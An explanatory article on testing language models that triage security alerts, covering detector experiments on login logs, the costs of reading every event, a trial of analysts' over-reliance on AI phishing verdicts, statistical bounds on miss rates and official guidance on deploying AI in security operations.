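Canale's detectors, run without the language model, did badly on the real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Even when he allowed 100 false alarms a day, ten times his usual limit, only one alert identified any of the staged attacks. The detector that raised it also produced 7.5 false alarms a day, or more than 400 over the 58 days of records.

A login record contains little more than who logged in to which machine and when, so an intruder on an unfamiliar machine looks like an employee helping a colleague. Such logins set off about 32,000 signals a day.

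Canale's fusion method gives little weight to signals that occur this often. If a single rule produced all 32,000 and each signal had a score of 0.9, each would have a weight of 0.9 / (1 + 32,000/10), or about 0.0003. Reaching the alert threshold of 0.7 would then take roughly 4,300 such signals about one person in quick succession. Increasing the weight would not solve the problem, because signals from legitimate logins would gain just as much weight.

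A second log could help distinguish the intruder from the helpful colleague. If the intruder starts a password-stealing tool on the new machine, a record of running programs would show it, and the colleague would not run such a tool. A list of repair jobs could explain the colleague's login.

Canale's simulation also suggests that combining sources helps detect attacks. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, removing the links between related people, devices and services lowered recall from 0.81 to 0.62 for attacks that left traces in two or more layers of the company's systems. For attacks visible in only one layer, recall fell only from 0.66 to 0.63.

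Learning the login patterns better did not help much either. A neural network trained on the Los Alamos records achieved an AUC of 0.94 at predicting which users and machines normally connect. But when it had to rank attack logins above legitimate ones, its AUC was only 0.56, close to chance. A simple count of each user's and machine's connections achieved 0.66 on the same task.

More detailed records from a single computer helped with detection but not with false alarms. On data from a DARPA exercise that recorded what each program did, graph fusion detected all three labelled attacks 140 seconds after they began. But it raised 109 false alarms a day, and no detector found any of the attacks when limited to ten a day.

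A language model that read the login lines directly would have the same few facts to work with, though none of this work tested one. The laboratory published other kinds of records alongside the logins, so someone could repeat the experiment with several sources.

### The cost of reading everything

In Canale's simulated company, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals and then 85 alerts for the language model. Each call cost $0.0008 and took 0.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with $0.009 and 6.1 seconds with Gemini 4. The table applies these figures to a model that reads every event.

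| What the model reads | Calls a day | Cost a day | Total response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alerts | 85 | $0.07 to $0.77 | 1.3 to 8.6 minutes |
| All events, in groups of 25 | 16,900 | $14 to $152 | 4 to 29 hours |
| Every event separately | 422,509 | $338 to $3,803 | 4.4 to 30 days |

The figures in the last row are somewhat too high, because a call about one event needs less text than a call about an alert. The middle row is a fairer comparison, since Canale's model received up to 25 events with each alert. The response times are also totals across all calls, and a service can answer many calls at once. Gemini 4 would have to handle about 30 calls at a time to keep up with one call per event.

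For a company of 200 employees, cost alone does not rule out having a language model read all the logs. Grouping the events and using the cheaper model would cost about $5,000 a year. For a large company with ten billion events a day, the same method would cost about $320,000 a day. Canale's ordinary detectors used about $0.0001 of computing a day, roughly an eighth of the cost of one call to the cheaper model.

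False alarms would be a problem even for the small company. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 16,900 groups, analysts would get about 169 false alarms a day. Staying within a limit of ten a day would require a false-positive rate below 0.06%.

Slow answers matter less when the model reads only alerts. In Canale's design, a slow answer delays one alert while the detectors keep processing new events.

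### Keeping logs in-house

Security logs show what named people do on their computers, and they also reveal an organisation's weak points. *REFINE*'s developers ruled out commercial AI services because the company's alert data could not leave its network. They instead used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and needs a lot of hardware to run. The university's agent mostly used a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters and ran on a single NVIDIA DGX Spark computer inside the SOC.

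Running a local model can cost more than calling a hosted one. For Canale's complete pipeline, two days of calls to Gemini 4 cost about $2, while reserving a graphics card for the same two days cost about $190. At those prices, the card becomes cheaper only above roughly 7,800 calls a day, and the pipeline made about 80. The cost comparison would be different for a team that already owns suitable hardware. The local model answered faster, in 0.26 to 0.66 seconds instead of 7.3.

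Confidentiality also makes field results hard to check. Banstola and colleagues cannot publish the tickets, the agent's transcripts or its code, because even the code would show which records the SOC consults and where its coverage ends.

### Analysts, false alarms and AI verdicts

Human triage is also an imperfect standard. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied how SOC analysts experience alarms. According to a survey by Ndichu and colleagues, the analysts felt that they made worse decisions under a steady stream of false alarms. Some coped by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title should not be read as a measured false-alarm rate. The survey also cites a separate measurement from one large SOC, which linked only about 0.01%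 of daily alerts to real attacks.

A language model could relieve analysts of some of this work, but it could also lead them to check less themselves. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than invented facts. One described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Another wanted models tuned to err towards false alarms.

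Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this effect for Microsoft, using the company's own product. The trial involved 167 professional analysts and real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group of 56 received the AI's verdicts with short explanations, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. (The remaining 59 had their emails sorted by the AI without knowing it.)

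The AI made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced some. Each analyst's set included one malicious email that the AI labelled harmless, with a plausible explanation, and one harmless email that it labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts misjudged the emails.

| Email | AI's verdict | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
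| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

When the AI wrongly labeled the attack "harmless", about 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. The AI's correct "harmless" verdicts also prevented many false alarms. Only these two differences are statistically significant. Analysts therefore relied heavily on "harmless" verdicts but checked "malicious" ones about as critically as they would have without AI.

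They had some reason to trust the AI. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and this was true of the emails they received. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email harmless earned more points on average when its chance of being malicious was below 20%. In a real SOC, a missed attack can do far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

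The trial used emails, and the effect on log alerts could be smaller or larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Checking a log alert often means searching several systems, which takes more work than reading an email, so there is some reason to expect at least as much over-reliance with logs as with emails.

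Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails that the AI labels harmless, because they usually agree with that label. If the AI were perfect, analysts who read only the flagged emails would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. If its precision and recall were both 80% and a fifth of the emails were malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many.

The cost of that policy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the AI labels 20 of them harmless. With the error rates in the table, the results would be:

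| Way of working | Malicious emails found |
|---|---|
| Analysts without AI read everything | 82 |
| Analysts with AI verdicts read everything | 81 |
| Analysts read only what the AI flags | 70 |

Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall between the first and last policies, so the gap between them is uncertain. But even analysts who trusted the AI too much would catch about 11 of the 20 attacks it classified as harmless, while automatic closing would miss all 20.

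## What would a test before deployment have to show?

Before relying on a language model, a security team would need evidence that it finds more attacks than the existing rules without overloading the analysts, and that it rarely closes the last open alert on a real attack. Showing the second takes many test attacks. If the model makes that mistake on none of 59 test attacks, the team can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 5%, and only if future attacks resemble those in the test.

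### The steps in order

1. Write down the model's task and the alert budget, because recall means little without the number of false alarms it costs.
2. Train on the organisation's own past logs and test on later ones, because a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training data.
3. Freeze the model version, prompt, parser and thresholds before scoring, because a threshold chosen with the test labels fits only that test.
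4. Keep some attack types out of training, tuning and prompt writing, because detectors usually find fewer attacks of new types.
5. Run the current rules on the same logs, with the exceptions that analysts normally add, because untuned rules are too easy to beat.
6. Count the attack cases that end with no open alert, because one open alert can be enough to reveal an attack.
7. Run the model beside the existing tools without authority to close anything, because a prepared test lacks much of the organisation's harmless activity.
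8. Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or log format, because each of these can change the verdicts.

### Details that change the result

A budget of ten false alarms a day is easy to state, but analysts may open related alerts together. Canale therefore also groups all alerts about one person, device or service within 24 hours into a "dossier". With the ten highest-scored dossiers a day, graph fusion found 46% of the attacks, tuned rules 25%, and simple fusion with tuned rules 21%. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, simple fusion had beaten the tuned rules by 11 percentage points. The unit can therefore reverse a ranking, and the team should pick the one that matches how its analysts work. (Ten dossiers could cover 46% of about 35 daily attacks only because some contained traces of several attacks, which would be unusual on a real network.)

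The right measure also depends on the task. For a model that removes alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the queue it removes at a fixed miss rate. For a model that sorts alerts, they recommend examining as many alerts as the analysts can handle in a day and comparing the result with a queue sorted by severity alone.

The test also needs a rule for tied scores. Suppose the analysts can read 10 more alerts, and the next 30 alerts have the same score, but only 3 are real. Counting the real ones first would credit the detector with all 3. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* instead uses the number expected from a random draw, which is 1 here. When Canale froze the thresholds and kept or dropped tied alerts as a group, the tuned rules lost 8 percentage points of recall.

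The choice of baseline matters even more. A program learned the exceptions for Canale's tuned rules from twelve hours of activity. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, these exceptions raised the rules' recall from 0 to 0.52, so comparing fusion with the untuned rules would have greatly overstated its benefit.

Someone other than the person who tunes the detector should write the held-out attacks. Writing the prompt also counts as tuning. If the prompt tells the model to look for logins from two distant cities, that attack type is no longer held out.

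For each missed attack, the team should record why it was missed. The logs may contain no trace of it, the detectors may have raised no alert, or the model may have closed the alert. A better model would help only in the last case.

### Where the attacks come from

Simulated attacks are the easiest to obtain for a test. A script can run the same attack many times, and the team knows exactly which events belong to it. But a detector can learn patterns specific to the script, such as a fixed timetable or an odd file name. Canale checked his simulator for such shortcuts by measuring how well each kind of information separated attack events from normal ones. Identifiers had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The format of the events had an AUC of 0.61, their timing 0.63, and their content 0.72. A team can run the same check, and if machine names or timestamps alone reveal the attacks,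 the test is too easy.

The harmless activity in a simulation can also be too regular, which makes attacks stand out. Running the attack scripts on the organisation's own network, or inserting their events into a copy of its real logs, avoids much of this problem. With insertion, the traces that a real attack would leave in other logs have to be added too.

A red team is made up of people who attack the organisation with its permission. They can adapt when something fails, and they leave traces on real machines alongside those of ordinary work. But a red team usually carries out few attacks, and these reflect its members' favourite tools and the limits the organisation sets. The labels can also be incomplete. For the DARPA exercise that Canale used, the available labels cover only three of the five attacks, so an evaluator would count correct alerts about the other two as false alarms. The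 red team should therefore log each action and its time.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), a government agency, suggests using AI to find actions that an intruder could take without triggering an alert. This could give a red team harder cases for testing the detector, although attacks devised by one model may be easier to detect if the detector uses a similar model.

An archive of past incidents contains attacks by real intruders on the organisation's own systems, but only those that somebody noticed. If the current rules detect 60% of attacks and nobody finds the rest, the archive holds only that 60%, and the rules appear to have a recall of 100%. Analysts may also have written some of the rules in response to those same incidents. The archive is therefore a poor basis for comparing a new model with the rules, though a model that misses several old incidents clearly has a problem.

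A team could get most of its test attacks from scripts and add a few from a red team and from past incidents. It should report the results for each source separately, because the scripted attacks would otherwise dominate the score.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose a model misses each attack with probability m, independently of the others. The probability that it misses none of n attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

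(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25, the bound is 11.3%. A model that misses 11.3% of attacks would still catch all 25 one time in twenty. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n.

If the model misses one or two attacks, the team needs more test attacks to reach the same bound. The table shows the smallest number for each case, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Misses in the test | Bound of 10% | Bound of 5% | Bound of 1% |
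|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Canale's results show that a small test can mislead. Gemini 4 missed none of the first 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, then missed 4 of the next 23. For all 48 attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 18%.

Only attacks that the model could have lost count towards n. Using all 127 attacks that the detectors found in Canale's first three periods, instead of the 25 that depended on Gemini 4, would give a bound of 2.3%. That bound applies to the whole pipeline and would no longer hold if fewer alerts bypassed the model.

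The attacks also have to be reasonably independent. Fifty runs of one script with different user names are closer to one attack than to fifty. Even when the attacks are varied, a model with a good overall result can still be weak against one type. If a test has six attacks of each of ten types and the model misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9% overall but 39% for any single type.

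Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of detecting all 59 attacks. If the test uses 124 attacks and allows up to two misses, the model's chance of passing rises to 55%, and the bound is still 5%. The team should choose the number of attacks and the permitted misses before the test starts.

Testing many models on the same attacks can make one look better than it is. A model that misses 10% of attacks has a 7% chance of catching all 25 in a test. If a team tests ten such models and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 25 is 53%. The team should test the model that scores best again on new attacks.

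### Will future attacks resemble the test?

The formula treats the test attacks as a random sample of future attacks. This is the weakest assumption in the procedure, because intruders choose methods they expect to work and change them when defenders recognize them. A larger test reduces the effect of chance but does not make the sample more representative.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many future attacks are of new types. If a is the miss rate on familiar types, b the miss rate on new ones and u the share of future attacks that are new:

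overall miss rate = (1 − u)a + ub

Canale's complete pipeline missed about 12% of familiar attacks and 83% of held-out ones. It would miss 26% of future attacks if one in five were of new types, and 47% if half were.

No team knows u in advance, and it tends to grow after training. In a separate experiment on program files, Canale trained a classifier on three months of data and tested it on the next eleven. Malware from families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of these files, compared with 97% to 99% of those from known families. Attacks in logs may change at a different pace, but test results will become outdated there too.

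Held-out types let the team estimate b, but only for new attacks that its members could think of. Results for familiar and held-out types should stay separate, because any combined score depends on a guess about u.

### A trial without authority

In the trial, the model receives the same alerts as the analysts. The team records the model's verdicts but hides them from the analysts, so that a "harmless" verdict cannot influence their decisions. Afterwards, the team examines every alert that an analyst escalated but the model would have closed.

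A trial of several weeks measures false alarms, unusable answers, delays and costs well, but it provides little evidence about missed attacks. Suppose 0.01% of alerts relate to real attacks, as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. If the model closed every alert and the team carefully rechecked 300 of them at random, the chance of finding even one attack alert would be about 3%. The team therefore has to stage attacks during the trial, preferably without telling the analysts on duty.

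The trial should also include some disruption to normal work. When Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to his simulation, false alarms from fusion rose from 30 to 35 a day.

If the results are good, the team can first let the model handle one kind of routine alert. Giving it more authority saves work but can leave more attacks running. In another of Canale's experiments, automatic responses to the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with 6 human reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity.

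Testing should continue after deployment. Canale proposes testing a detector every night on newly simulated attacks and comparing the results with a reference. A team should also track the number of alerts, because a detector can still rank attacks above harmless events almost perfectly when its threshold no longer gives the intended false alarm rate. The malware classifier's AUC never fell below 0.9986 in the eleven months, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

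A detector should also be tested again when it loses a log source. The recall of Canale's fusion detector fell from 0.72 to 0.28 without records of running programs. Removing the system-monitoring logs, which made up 14% of all events, made no measurable difference.

### What official bodies ask for

The most relevant official guidance comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand as co-authors. The agencies warn that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited testing are not enough. They tell organisations to:

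- test a tool in their own environment before production use, including with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity;
- test how defence continues if the tool fails;
- monitor the tool for declining performance;
- require human approval for high-impact actions, and limit automatic ones to narrow, preapproved and reversible steps.

It is unclear how the last recommendation applies to closing an alert. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, so the step is technically reversible, but somebody first has to notice the mistake. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a SOC gradually becomes confident that its AI platform suppresses false alarms correctly. The agencies do not explain how the SOC would check for attacks among the suppressed alerts.

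The US standards agency NIST has published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). They give high priority to using AI to scan logs for anomalies and recommend that people confirm the findings. They also recommend adversarial tests, blocking deployment if quality drops, and defining triggers for withdrawing an AI component. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name.

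Reviewers who check only what the AI finds will catch false alarms but miss the attacks it dismissed. Megas and colleagues partly address this by recommending a review of the AI's incident classifications, but they don't state how many to review. They also recommend sharing confidence scores with findings, which is useful only if someone has checked that the scores are calibrated.

In May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to a summary by GovConExec, the guidance recommends adversarial testing, human oversight of high-impact actions, and deployment in phases with increasing autonomy. This advice is consistent with a trial in which the model starts without authority.

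Neither the Australian guidance nor the detection chapter of the NIST draft sets a minimum number of test attacks, a maximum miss rate or a requirement to hold out attack types. A hospital and a small shop can accept different risks, which is a good reason not to set one miss rate for everyone. But the agencies could ask every organisation to record the number and types of attacks it tested and how many the model missed.

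### What a small team can afford

A team of two or three analysts could reasonably object that it has no time to stage 299 attacks, though the computing is cheap. At the prices Canale paid, about 1.2 cents per call to Gemini 4, testing 59 attacks with five alerts each would cost less than $5. In the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, nine organisations that used AI to search public code for weaknesses spent a total of £13,000 on tokens in a month, or about £1,400 each. That was a different task, and the figure excludes the time people spent checking the results.

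The main expense is staff time. If one attack takes two hours to prepare, run and check, 59 attacks take about three working weeks and 299 take about fifteen.

Several small organisations could share that work, or a vendor could do it for all its customers. Each customer would then only have to measure false alarms on its own logs and run a few local attacks, which are still needed because a shared test cannot show how the product copes with that customer's missing logs or unusual software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests questions to ask vendors, including how they test performance in real operations and how the product handles new attack techniques. A buyer should also ask how many attacks the vendor tested, which types it held out and how many the product missed.

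A team can also do less testing if it gives the model less authority. If the model only collects evidence for alerts that analysts will read anyway, its mistakes are less likely to hide an attack, although analysts may still rely on the model too much.

A test with even ten varied attacks is worth running because it is good at exposing bad models. When Gemini 4 judged every alert without limits on what it could close, it lost 12 of 39 detected attacks. A model with that miss rate would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten attacks without a miss. But a perfect result would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, far too high to justify letting the model close alerts.
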